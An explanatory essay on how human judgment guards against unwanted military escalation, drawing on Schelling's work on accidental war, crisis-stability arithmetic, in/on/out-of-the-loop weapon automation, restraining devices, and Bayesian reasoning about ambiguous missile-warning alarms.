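# Human judgment as a safeguard against unwanted military escalation

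## Escalation, crisis stability and degrees of automation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. It can turn a clash between two patrols into a war between their countries, and since 1945 the worst possible outcome has been a nuclear exchange. Armed forces have long placed people in this process who can hesitate, refuse or ask again, such as an officer on watch, a commander who must confirm an order, or a head of government. Machines now do some of these people's work, and strategists disagree about whether removing people from decisions to fire makes war more likely. Much of the argument goes back to Thomas Schelling, an American economist and nuclear strategist, who held that wars start through decisions, not accidents.

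In a hypothetical crisis, two governments have been quarrelling over an island for three weeks, and a frigate is in a narrow strait at night. Its radar shows an aircraft 40 kilometres away, closing at 250 metres a second, which will put it overhead in 160 seconds. The aircraft sends no identification signal, and nobody aboard answers the radio. The frigate's missile system has three settings. On "ask", the console displays a proposed shot, and the system fires only if an officer approves. On "warn", the console announces the shot, and the system fires after a ten-second countdown unless somebody cancels. On "fire", the system fires as soon as the track meets the programmed criteria.

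Suppose the missile shoots down the aircraft. The escalation was deliberate if the captain recognised an enemy patrol plane, knew that the other government would treat its loss as an escalation, and gave the order anyway. Escalation is inadvertent when the act is intended but crosses a line the captain did not know about. For example, the captain might have mistaken the aircraft for an unmanned drone and shot it down as a nuisance, unaware that the other government had resolved to treat an attack on any of its aircraft as an act of war. Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act, as when a software fault launches the missile with the switch on "ask", or a sailor fires without orders.

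The case of a captain who orders a shot at a supposed fighter and hits an airliner is harder to classify. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a study of automation and nuclear risk, counts human error among the causes of accidental escalation, alongside malfunctions and incomplete control over one's own forces. On that reading, hitting the airliner is an accident, even though a person decided to fire.

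Unwanted escalation can have ordinary causes. In 1995 NATO planners in Bosnia chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target because they suited the job, and Serb leaders read the choice as a major escalation. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain ordered the Royal Air Force to raid Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

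Each kind of escalation calls for a different remedy. The threat of retaliation may deter a commander from escalating deliberately, but not from crossing a line the commander doesn't know about. Someone has to make that line known, and governments often fail to do so, either because they don't want to reveal a weakness or because they haven't decided where the line is. Accidental escalation calls for locks, tests and drills, and for patience from the other side. These measures have mostly worked so far. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, though accidents have raised tensions many times, and the MIT Center for International Studies finds few wars that began without policymakers' authorisation.

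### Crises that reward haste

Whether an incident in the strait escalates depends partly on what each government stands to lose by waiting. Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first or quickly, even when war seems near. Schelling and other strategists developed the idea early in the Cold War. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, quote a definition from a 1985 study of missile defence by the US Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of Congress. It defines crisis stability as the degree to which the characteristics of strategic forces might, in a crisis, "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons". They also quote the study's test, under which a weapon is destabilising if it would give a government in a crisis strong new reasons to strike, especially "before there is much time to collect reliable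 information". The definition concerns nuclear forces, but the test applies equally to an encounter between two frigates.

Pre-emption means striking because one believes the other side is about to strike. The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that a leader would be more tempted to do it the smaller the chance of avoiding war altogether, and the larger the advantage of going first over going second. A little arithmetic makes the point. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the probability that the enemy will attack. Let *S* be the damage from being struck first, and *F* the damage from striking first and then taking whatever retaliation the enemy can still manage. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, its expected cost is *pS*, and striking looks cheaper once

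*p* > *F*/*S*.

If going first halves the damage, the threshold is 0.5, and a leader who thinks an attack slightly more likely than not has a reason to launch. If going first reduces the damage by only a twentieth, the leader would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming. As the agency acknowledged, real decisions also depend on doctrine, the temperament of leaders and how the crisis began, but the calculation still shows why the gap between *F* and *S* matters so much. The other leader can make the same calculation, and when each side knows that the other would gain by going first, each has grounds to raise its own estimate of *p*.

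Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, closes most of that gap. It requires that both the warheads and the chain of command survive, and that the weapons can reach their targets. Missile submarines that an enemy cannot find therefore add to crisis stability, while large numbers of accurate multiple-warhead missiles reduce it because they threaten the other side's retaliatory forces. Second-strike capability also gives leaders time to exercise judgment. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that both superpowers could still inflict devastating retaliation after a full-scale first strike, so their leaders could take time and try to calm a crisis.

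In their *Introduction* to a set of essays on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) worry that AI-assisted surveillance, combined with stealthy autonomous systems and very fast munitions, could put even submarines and mobile missiles at some additional risk. A government that fears losing these weapons has a motive to automate. Horowitz and colleagues expect the riskier uses of autonomy to appeal most to states that doubt their ability to retaliate.

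Arms-race stability concerns how planned deployments affect the scope and pace of an arms race, that is, whether each side's purchases prompt more by the other. If the frigate's navy buys a faster missile system and the neighbour responds with a faster aircraft, the resulting race may run for twenty years without a crisis. Crisis stability, by contrast, concerns whether either captain can safely wait tonight. The two affect each other. Altmann and Sauer point out that multiple-warhead missiles came out of an arms race and made crises more dangerous, and that worry about crises in turn helped to produce the nuclear submarine. They expect autonomous weapons to harm both kinds of stability.

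Evenly matched forces do not guarantee stability either. The Office of Technology Assessment considered a case in which both superpowers had missile defences good enough to blunt a retaliation weakened by a first strike, but not a full attack. Each side might then be able to save itself, but only by striking first.

### The steps of an engagement

Automation enters a use of force at five points: detecting, identifying, deciding, firing and assessing. In the strait, detecting means picking up the aircraft on radar, and identifying means working out whether it is a fighter, an airliner or a drone. Deciding, also called the engagement decision, means choosing whether to use a weapon against a particular target or group of targets. Firing covers the launch and the missile's guidance, and assessing means finding out whether the missile hit and whether the threat is over.

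Some defensive weapons have been automated for decades. Altmann and Sauer note that some systems mounted on ships or trailers can identify, track and engage incoming missiles or mortar shells by themselves, and that crews can set them to operate without a human decision because there may be no time for one. The 1985 missile-defence study shows how engineering demands favour automation. It gives each layer of a defence five tasks (surveillance, telling warheads from decoys, tracking, destruction and kill assessment), but does not include deciding whether to shoot. The last layer might have only tens of seconds to launch its interceptors once warheads re-entered the atmosphere.

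Missile warning is also automated, but it produces a report, which a person can disbelieve. Trinkunas and Lin recount that both superpowers had false alarms of nuclear attack during the Cold War that went no further because individuals second-guessed the machines. When software also makes the engagement decision, a mistake in detection or identification can lead directly to a launch.

US policy also draws its main line at the choice of targets. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lets a "semi-autonomous" weapon find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in, but the operator must choose which targets to engage. Almost every other step can therefore be automated without the weapon counting as autonomous.

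Automating a decision to fire moves human judgment to an earlier moment. A captain who sets a ship's weapons at dusk to fire automatically has made a decision about every track that will meet the criteria before dawn, without having seen any of them. An officer looking at one track at 2 a.m. can consider things the ship's sensors don't measure, such as a late airliner, an exercise somebody mentioned at supper, or news that the two foreign ministers have agreed to meet. Older military automation follows if-then rules that people wrote in advance. Horowitz and colleagues find that it can be more reliable than people in predictable settings but often does badly in novel ones, and crises tend to be novel.

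An automated shot is also hard for the other side to interpret. A government that loses an aircraft to a warship's missile cannot tell whether the captain ordered the launch, failed to cancel it or did not know about it, so it may mistake an accident for a deliberate attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

The settings on the frigate's switch correspond to the usual terms. On "ask", a human is in the loop and must approve each engagement. On "warn", a human is on the loop and can stop an engagement but need not approve it. On "fire", the human is out of the loop and can neither approve nor stop one. If the officer freezes, the missile launches on "warn" and "fire" but not on "ask".

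The Pentagon uses slightly different categories. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), being in the loop roughly matches its semi-autonomous category, and being on the loop comes closest to its operator-supervised autonomous category. The Pentagon counts a supervised weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if a person can stop it. Under the Pentagon's directive, supervised systems that defend crewed ships or bases by intercepting objects in fast or massed attacks skip the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

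These labels describe how a force uses a weapon as much as what the weapon can do. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly complete a mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The difference depends on software settings and standing orders, both of which a navy under pressure could change in an afternoon.

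Circumstances can also change after a human approves an attack. Under the Pentagon's rules, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original approval still allows the swarm to hunt down the tanks one by one.

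"Automatic" and "autonomous" are even harder to separate. Altmann and Sauer use "automatic" for weapons that repeat programmed actions within tight limits, in fairly controlled surroundings and against objects such as incoming shells. They describe an autonomous weapon as one that works for long periods in open and changing surroundings, may attack occupied vehicles or people on foot, and may learn as it operates. They concede that many systems fall in between. A gun that shoots down shells looks automatic, but they hesitate to call it that if it also fires back at whoever launched them, and such a gun no longer looks purely defensive.

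Whether autonomous weapons are new depends on how the term is defined. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that they were not yet operational. According to Just Security, the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, arguably already met the Pentagon's definition. The frigate's missile system, when set to "fire", would be automatic by Altmann and Sauer's standard and autonomous by the Pentagon's. The Pentagon's is more useful for assessing the risk of escalation because it depends on whether a person still makes the engagement decision, not on how sophisticated the software is.

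There is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In the United States, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered an update of the Pentagon directive within 90 days and a yearly review after that. The same month, a Senate committee backed a bill requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive already uses that wording, but the phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

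One argument against automating the decision to fire is that requiring a person to make it helps keep a crisis from becoming a war, so automation makes war more likely. Horowitz and colleagues counter that, in nuclear operations, well-used automation can prevent accidents and give the people in charge more time to think.

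## Schelling on accidents, decisions and restraining devices

When Schelling took up accidental nuclear war in 1960, most of what the public knew about it came from novels. He was then a professor of economics at Harvard and had worked at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. One thriller, Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, impressed him. In it, an American general who thinks war with the Soviet Union is inevitable tries to force his own government into starting it, and the two governments bargain at the last minute. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, took from the book a question that he thought analysts had neglected. What, apart from luck, determines whether an accident, a false alarm or a piece of mischief leads to war?

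Schelling argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor can look like a missile on a radar screen, and a nuclear weapon can fall out of an aeroplane in peacetime, as newspapers had reported. Either event leads to war only if someone in command of armed forces responds by starting one. He concluded that the remedy is "not just preventing accidents but constraining decisions".

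Schelling's claim that wars are caused by decisions rather than accidents is close to true by definition, since a side that fights has normally decided to. It is still useful because it draws attention to the time between an accident and the response. A software fault on a frigate could launch a missile and kill another country's aircrew without anybody having decided anything. Whether that country's government then attacks depends on people who may have an hour to think, or may believe they have two minutes. The claim would no longer hold if that government's missiles also fired back without an order.

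Schelling thought that frightened governments weigh costs too, whereas strategists usually pictured deterrence as working on calm, calculating leaders and accidents as something that could start a war despite it. A frightened government compares starting a war with suffering a worse one, rather than with peace, so striking first can look like the cautious choice. Some threats therefore backfire. Although the prospect of American retaliation would deter Soviet leaders from attacking, expecting an American first strike would give them a reason to attack sooner.

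All of this depends on a large advantage in going first, which is the gap between *F* and *S* in the earlier arithmetic. Schelling called that advantage the crucial premise of the idea of accidental war.

### Forces that can wait

Schelling's main illustration was airborne alert, which meant keeping some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. Critics alleged that this caused more accidents than keeping them on the ground. Schelling was willing to suppose they were right, but he denied that accidental war was therefore more likely. An enemy cannot destroy airborne bombers on their runways, so a president who receives an ambiguous radar report has less reason to act on it. By the same logic, a force with an excellent safety record could be very dangerous in a crisis if a single surprise attack would wipe it out.

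The critics also called the flights provocative. Schelling replied that the main motive for an American attack would be fear of a Soviet one, so whatever reassured the Americans should reassure the Soviets too. He claimed only that this would tend to counter the provocation, and Soviet leaders did not sound reassured about American bombers. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, a history of Schelling's early work on deterrence, quotes a 1957 interview in which Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, warned that a pilot on alert might suffer a "mental blackout" and take the slightest signal as an order to attack. The remark is weak evidence of what Khrushchev feared, because it was also useful propaganda.

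A country can protect its ability to retaliate in two ways. Radar, infrared satellites and alarms that report nuclear explosions may give it the few minutes it needs to launch. Alternatively, it can put its weapons in hardened silos, on submarines or on mobile launchers, where they can survive an attack that nobody saw coming. Money spent on one isn't available for the other, but Schelling thought a second conflict between them more important. A leader whose forces must launch within fifteen minutes can act on a warning and risk starting a war over a false alarm, or wait and risk losing the means to retaliate. A leader whose forces will still be there tomorrow can use the fifteen minutes to find out what happened. (How long it pays to wait depends on the odds that the alarm is real and on the cost of delay.)

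Schelling thought that forces able to survive a surprise attack added security in two ways. The side that had them could wait, and an enemy who knew this would be less afraid to wait too. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he reduced the point to a rule, "When in doubt, wait," which both sides could follow if neither gained much by going first. He contrasted it with the older military maxim of acting at once when in doubt, because the enemy will not hesitate.

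This reasoning led Schelling to disagree with people who saw accidental war as a reason to cut arsenals. Goldstein and Miller, in *Accidental War*, agreed with him that the danger lay more in fallible human judgment than in defective weapons, but they expected the danger to grow with the number and power of the weapons. Schelling thought a small arsenal could be worse, because its owner would have to use it in a hurry. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and that each missile fired at it has an even chance of destroying one of its own. If the country has 200 missiles, an attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Schelling warned that the example was too specialised to make a strong case for an arms race, but it shows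 why he refused to judge the risk of accidental war by counting weapons.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two sides can frighten each other into a war that neither wants. Schelling analysed this problem in a 1958 RAND paper, "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and so may fire in what he regards as self-defence.

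Schelling tried to show with a simple game that fears of surprise attack build on each other, but found that, for calculating players, they do not. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He also gave each side a known chance of attacking against its own better judgment, through irrationality or a mistake. If that chance is 0.2 on both sides, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. If either side's chance is above 0.5, the other does better to attack first, so both attack. If both chances are below 0.5, fears about the other side's fears add nothing to the danger, provided that both sides know the true odds.

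According to Wilson, this disappointed Schelling, who wanted a model in which the risk of war could rise by degrees. He found several ways to build one, the simplest of which used nervousness. If the householder's hand shakes more as the burglar looks more frightened, and the burglar reacts in the same way, the chance of a shot rises each time they look at each other. The risk can also rise gradually when a committee votes on whether to attack, because a greater perceived threat wins over a few more members, and chance absences may then decide the vote.

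Schelling's most important version of the argument works even if nobody panics. A warning system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or fail to recognize a real bomber, and for a given budget, reducing one error makes the other more likely. A government that grows more worried about surprise attack will reasonably retaliate on less evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other government reason to require less evidence too. Depending on the numbers, these adjustments either level off or keep growing. In Schelling's work on deterrence, "stability" was originally a technical term for the case where they level off.

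In this model both governments can be better off if they make their warning systems less sensitive, but neither can easily check that the other has done so, because sensitivity depends partly on how long a commander will wait to be sure. Schelling therefore looked for steps that an enemy could see. The richer side might pay to improve the poorer side's warning system, or a country might visibly give up some of its ability to attack by surprise. He compared the two countries to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business.

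### Proving that no attack is under way

In the next chapter of the book, Schelling asked how the United States could convince Soviet leaders that it was not launching a surprise attack if they wrongly suspected that it was. Words might be enough in a few cases. If a nuclear weapon exploded by accident on a Soviet base, for example, Moscow could help by quickly telling Washington that it knew the explosion was an accident and not the start of an American attack. Usually, though, a government would have to show where its forces were and that it couldn't exploit their position if the other side believed it.

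Schelling worked through a scenario that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had put to the press in 1958. Radar operators on both sides mistake meteors or interference for an attack, and both sides send their bombers. The two fleets notice each other over the Arctic, and each concludes that the attack is real. The governments now have hours at best to find a way to turn both fleets round that never gives either side a dangerous advantage and lets each see that the other is complying. Schelling suggested, among other things, that aircraft might deliberately parade in front of the other side's radar.

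In ordinary arms inspection, inspectors look for violations, and if they find none over a long period, governments presume that there are none. A crisis leaves no time for that, but it also changes the motives of the government under inspection. An innocent government wants the enemy to see the evidence, and wants the inspection to be hard to cheat so that the enemy will believe the result. Schelling recommended building spare capacity into any inspection system for use in a military crisis. Inspectors monitoring a ban on nuclear tests, for example, could have the transport, radios and training to serve as witnesses in one.

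### Four kinds of restraining device

A restraining device is any mechanism, procedure or institution that delays, checks or blocks a hasty or unauthorised use of force. The phrase seems to be a later label for Schelling's idea. He wrote of "constraining decisions" in the 1960 essay, and "restraining device" does not appear there, in the two chapters on surprise attack, or in his discussion of stability in *Arms and Influence*. The devices he and others described fall fairly naturally into four kinds: physical locks on weapons, rules for people, delays and double checks in decisions, and arrangements between adversaries.

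The standard example of a physical lock is the permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, describes it alongside other technical measures, such as explosives that are hard to set off by accident. These explosives make an accident less likely, while the lock stops someone without authority from acting on a decision to use the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the president has authorised it, and never otherwise. Each lock helps meet the second half of that requirement but adds a part that could malfunction when the order is genuine.

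Rules for people include screening those who handle weapons and limiting who may give which orders. Schelling noted public hints, some from Khrushchev, that screening might not catch every disturbed officer in either air force. The plot of *Red Alert* depends on a general who holds the right post and gets a few lucky breaks. Good rules and reliable communications also cost money, and Schelling warned that skimping on them could leave even a force with few weapons poorly protected against confusion and mischief.

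Delays and double checks affect the decision itself. Wilson describes a Cold War example from a 1956 RAND report by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and two colleagues. Strategic Air Command, the US bomber force, wanted its aircraft off the ground within minutes of an alarm, but many alarms would be false. Under a procedure known as "fail-safe", the bombers would fly to a set point and continue to their targets only if they received a special order. If no order arrived, even because a radio had broken, they would return. Strategic Air Command adopted the procedure, and in April 1958 its commander explained it to the National Security Council. The procedure gave the American government more time, but John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, immediately saw that it could give the Soviet government a reason to hurry. Soviet leaders who detected the bombers might not know whether the attack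 was real, and might launch their own.

Schelling wrote in his 1966 book that bombers turned back would also come home short of fuel and out of step with one another, with tired crews, and would be less ready for war than before they took off. Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reproduces the passage. A president who had sent the bombers up would know this, which would weigh against recalling them. Schelling compared the problem to the railway mobilisations of 1914, which were hard to stop once they had begun.

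An officer who must approve each shot from the frigate is also a check of this kind. Switching the system to "fire" removes that check but does not change the locks, the rules or any understanding with the neighbouring government.

Arrangements between adversaries include the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which Schelling called "at least a ceremony" that acknowledged the problem. In the 1960 essay he discussed a proposal by Christian Herter, Dulles's successor, for observers who could confirm in a crisis that neither side was preparing to attack. Observers can do harm if they help an enemy target the forces they are watching, or tell it when those forces are out of action. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds had once grounded much of the American bomber fleet, and he thought it better for an enemy not to know exactly when such things happened.

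Schelling gave particular attention to phased stand-downs, which he called "synchronized relaxation". If an incident has sent both sides to maximum alert and both now know it was a mistake, each is hard to surprise while the alert lasts, but also well placed to attack if the other relaxes too early. Neither can stay on alert forever, since crews tire and aircraft need fuel, and false alarms are more likely in the meantime. The two governments need a schedule for standing down together, and he thought they should work out what would be acceptable before they needed it.

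Schelling did not claim that a human decision-maker is enough to make a crisis safe. If an attack would destroy the country's forces, a leader with fifteen minutes to decide may launch because waiting looks reckless. The leader may also refuse to act, and Schelling observed that the finest warning equipment is useless if the person at the top is "too indecisive, or too wise" to respond as fast as a computer. Good judgment then weakens the deterrent, because an enemy who counts on it may be more willing to attack. In *Arms and Influence* he added that any leader managing a country on the brink of war would be inexperienced at it and would probably understand little about the other side's alert procedures. The "ask" setting likewise offers limited protection if the frigate's captain expects to lose the ship by waiting.

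### Historians' doubts

Wilson argues that secure retaliatory forces and stable deterrence are ideas with separate origins, which the usual account combines when it credits Schelling with seeing that such forces make deterrence stable. Schelling wrote "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack" in London in early 1958, as a newcomer to nuclear strategy, and Wilson finds no sign that he had seen RAND's studies of how to protect bombers. He did know a technique from the 1940s, when he built Keynesian models of the national economy. Economists used such models to find out whether a disturbance, such as a fall in investment, would die away or grow. Schelling applied the same mathematical test to two governments' chances of attacking by mistake.

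Wohlstetter had argued for years that bombers needed protection, without calling the result stability. The word appeared in his lecture notes in May 1958, the month after RAND first printed Schelling's paper. Schelling then spent a year at RAND, and by December he was writing that the balance is stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. The argument about survivable forces in "Meteors, Mischief, and War" therefore owes much to Wohlstetter. Historians still disagree about how to divide the credit among Schelling, Wohlstetter and Bernard Brodie, another early nuclear strategist.

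The idea's odd origin doesn't make it wrong. Wilson's more damaging charge is that strategists adopted "stability" to justify deployments they already wanted, and kept treating it as an objective property of weapons after they had forgotten the model behind it. He also notes that Keynesian models of this type failed badly in the 1970s, when unemployment and inflation rose together. That failure doesn't refute the simpler argument, which needs no equations, that a government with secure forces doesn't have to act at once, but it is a reason to distrust anyone who claims to know how large a shock a nuclear standoff can absorb.

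Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, questions the history on which early stability theory rested. Schelling and his colleagues feared another Pearl Harbor and another 1914. But all sides understood that the Roosevelt government's demands of Japan made war very likely, so only the place of the attack was a surprise. Most historians now think deliberate political choices caused the First World War, and no longer think railway timetables forced it on governments that wanted peace. Gavin finds little evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or runaway military measures have been the main causes of modern wars, though he cites a 2021 article in which Andrew Szarejko takes a different view, based on US wars against Native Americans.

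The scarcity of accidental wars is consistent with Schelling's premise that accidents do not cause wars. He also accepted in *Arms and Influence* that governments can start a war deliberately however stable the weapons are. The scarcity is harder to reconcile with his claim that the danger was urgent, and it does not show how much restraining devices have helped. A crisis may have ended quietly because an officer asked for confirmation, or because neither government had much reason to fight. Evidence from before 1945 is also of limited use, since no government in 1914 had to decide within fifteen minutes.

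Gavin's other main complaint is that Schelling worked against his own advice. While writing about how to make war by mistake less likely, Schelling was also developing ways to exploit the fear of it, including threats that deliberately left some of the outcome to chance. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling treated nuclear weapons as a means of bargaining. Schelling wrote that if the United States used them, it should choose targets to convey the risk of general war to Soviet leaders rather than for their military value. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official of the period, later objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, the Americans would answer with twelve, and at some point somebody would decide to go for the full advantage of a first strike.

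Schelling may have seen less of a contradiction. Wilson suggests that he thought the system was stable enough to take a shock, and Schelling wrote that a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if it makes the passengers more careful. But this depends on the passengers noticing the danger in time, and Nitze objected that they might not. It is uncertain how far any of these ideas guided policy. Gavin sees Schelling's influence in both the arms-control treaties of 1972 and the American bombing of North Vietnam. But according to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, Schelling later said that his theories had never directly influenced US policy in the Cold War.

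The timing of the Cold War's calmer periods also gives reason not to overstate the role of weapons. Relations in Europe settled down in 1963, when the United States promised to keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union dropped its demands on West Berlin. Gavin points out that the United States then had a large nuclear advantage, the opposite of what stability theory recommends. Relations worsened again in the 1970s, after both countries signed treaties meant to make deterrence stable. An extra hour to check a radar report might have kept Kennedy and Khrushchev out of a war that neither wanted, but it would not have settled their dispute over West Berlin.

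## How long to wait after an ambiguous alarm

Waiting to check an alarm is useful only if the answer could change the decision. Suppose that both governments in the island dispute have nuclear missiles. On the twenty-second night, a satellite belonging to the frigate's government reports a launch from the neighbour's territory, and the prime minister must strike at once or wait. (The numbers here are illustrative.) A war that the prime minister starts would bring a loss of 80 (*F* in the earlier arithmetic), and a war that the neighbour starts would bring a loss of 100 (*S*). The first loss is smaller because striking first would destroy some of the neighbour's missiles on the ground. Peace brings no loss, and *p* is now the chance that the alarm is real.

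As before, waiting is better as long as *p* is below *F*/*S*, which here is 0.8. If the prime minister thinks the alarm is 70 per cent likely to be real, waiting leads to an average loss of 70 and striking to a loss of 80.

The RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He thought a low threshold was dangerous because every warning system occasionally produces ambiguous signs of attack, and a leader with a low threshold could rationally strike in response to one. If a country's forces are so secure that being struck first is no worse than striking first, *S* equals *F* and the threshold is 1, so an alarm that leaves any doubt never justifies a strike.

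Each side's weapons also affect the other side's threshold. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put American missiles on fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. They would add little to American retaliation, since a Soviet surprise attack could destroy them, but they would make an American first strike much more damaging. If the neighbour in the example bought such missiles, *F* might stay at 80 while *S* rose to 160. The prime minister's threshold would then fall from 0.8 to 0.5, making a mistaken attack on the neighbour more likely. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) made a similar comparison for the superpowers and, like Schelling, found that the type and basing of weapons mattered more than their number.

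The threshold also falls if peace itself brings losses. If peace means the loss of the island, valued at 40, waiting brings that loss even when the alarm is false, and the threshold drops to 0.67. Ellsberg listed losses in a limited war, failing alliances and uprisings at home among the things that could lower a government's threshold in this way.

### What one alarm proves

The satellite detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of quiet days, or about once in three years. That sounds reliable enough to act on, but *p* also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior probability. Bayes' rule combines the two:

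*p* = *dπ* / (*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)),

where *π* is the prior, *d* is the share of attacks that the satellite detects, and *f* is its false-alarm rate.

If the prior in normal times is 1 in 100,000 per day, ten million such days would bring 100 attacks, of which the satellite would report 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. If the prior in the crisis is 1 in 100 per day, ten thousand such days would also bring 100 attacks and 99 correct reports, but only about 10 false alarms, so *p* is about 91 per cent. With the same satellite, an alarm in the crisis therefore puts the prime minister above the threshold for striking.

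Suppose there is also a radar that is as accurate as the satellite and whose errors are independent of the satellite's. It would miss the attack in about 1 of the 99 real alarms and detect nothing in almost all of the 10 false ones. So when the radar detects nothing, about 1 alarm in 11 is real, and *p* falls to 9 per cent, which means the prime minister should wait.

| Evidence | Chance the attack is real in normal times | Chance the attack is real in the crisis |
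|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm only | 1% | 91% |
| Satellite alarm, and the radar reports an attack | 91% | 99.99% |
| Satellite alarm, and the radar reports nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

On these figures, striking immediately brings a loss of 80. Waiting for the radar, and striking only if it confirms the attack, brings an average loss of about 73 if the delay itself does no harm. The prime minister should therefore wait unless the delay would raise the loss from striking above about 88.

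In a crisis, governments may stop waiting for a second source to confirm a warning, just when they most need one. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models the risk that the United States or Russia launches missiles over a false alarm. It assumes that both countries want evidence from both satellites and radar in normal times but would act on either one in a crisis, to save time. Analysts disagree about what the real policies are. An appendix cites Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, on how the North American Aerospace Defense Command judged warnings. By his account, the command gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the political situation, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence.

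Those weights happen to fit the example, where the move from normal times to the crisis and a confirming radar report each raise the odds of an attack about a thousandfold. But a crisis can last for weeks, and the intelligence sign stays positive throughout, so a single false alarm from one sensor is enough to supply the second sign.

A loss of sensor data can also be misleading. According to Blair, American officers worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be the work of saboteurs, and in a nuclear crisis they would have counted it as a sign of attack. If the prime minister's radar goes dead, and radars are ten times as likely to go dead during an attack as on a quiet day, *p* rises from 91 to 99 per cent. The officers on duty need to know whether the radar is working and detecting nothing, or has failed.

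The two sensors may also share a weakness. If half of the satellite's false alarms also set off the radar, perhaps because both use the same software, two alarms in normal times mean only a 2 per cent chance of attack, instead of 91 per cent. Or if the neighbour has missiles that the radar misses half the time, a satellite alarm with no radar alarm in the crisis would leave *p* at 83 per cent, still above the threshold. Adding sensors of the same kind may therefore make a government more confident without giving it much more information.

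How much checking a government can do depends on how long it has. Barrett and colleagues assumed that operators need about 3.5 minutes on average to resolve a low-level alarm, with some taking much longer. The chance that a false alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is then e^(−*w*/3.5). For Russian leaders warned of land-based missiles in a crisis, the most likely decision time in the model is 16 minutes, which leaves about 1 per cent of false alarms unresolved. For American leaders warned of missiles from a nearby submarine, it is 3.25 minutes, which leaves about 40 per cent unresolved. Russian leaders facing a submarine attack have practically no time.

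Barrett and colleagues modelled the effect of the United States and Russia keeping their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. The median estimate of the annual risk of inadvertent nuclear war fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent if both countries did so, and to 0.5 per cent if only one did. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The model's 90 per cent range for the current risk runs from 0.02 to 7 per cent. Since no leader is known to have received a top-level false warning during a US–Russian crisis, the model treats every probability of launching in response, from 0 to 1, as equally likely.

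### Adding a person to the check

Now suppose that software can launch the prime minister's missiles when the satellite reports an attack, but only if an officer agrees. This is joint authority, and it works like the "ask" setting on the frigate. On its own, the software would launch by mistake on 1 quiet day in 1,000. If the officer wrongly accepts 1 false alarm in 20, that falls to 1 day in 20,000. If the officer has come to trust the machine and accepts 9 false alarms in 10, the officer barely reduces the risk, to about 1 day in 1,100.

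The "warn" setting can make even a good officer less effective. An officer who would reject 19 out of 20 false alarms, but who manages to cancel the launch in time in only half of cases, prevents slightly less than half of mistaken launches.

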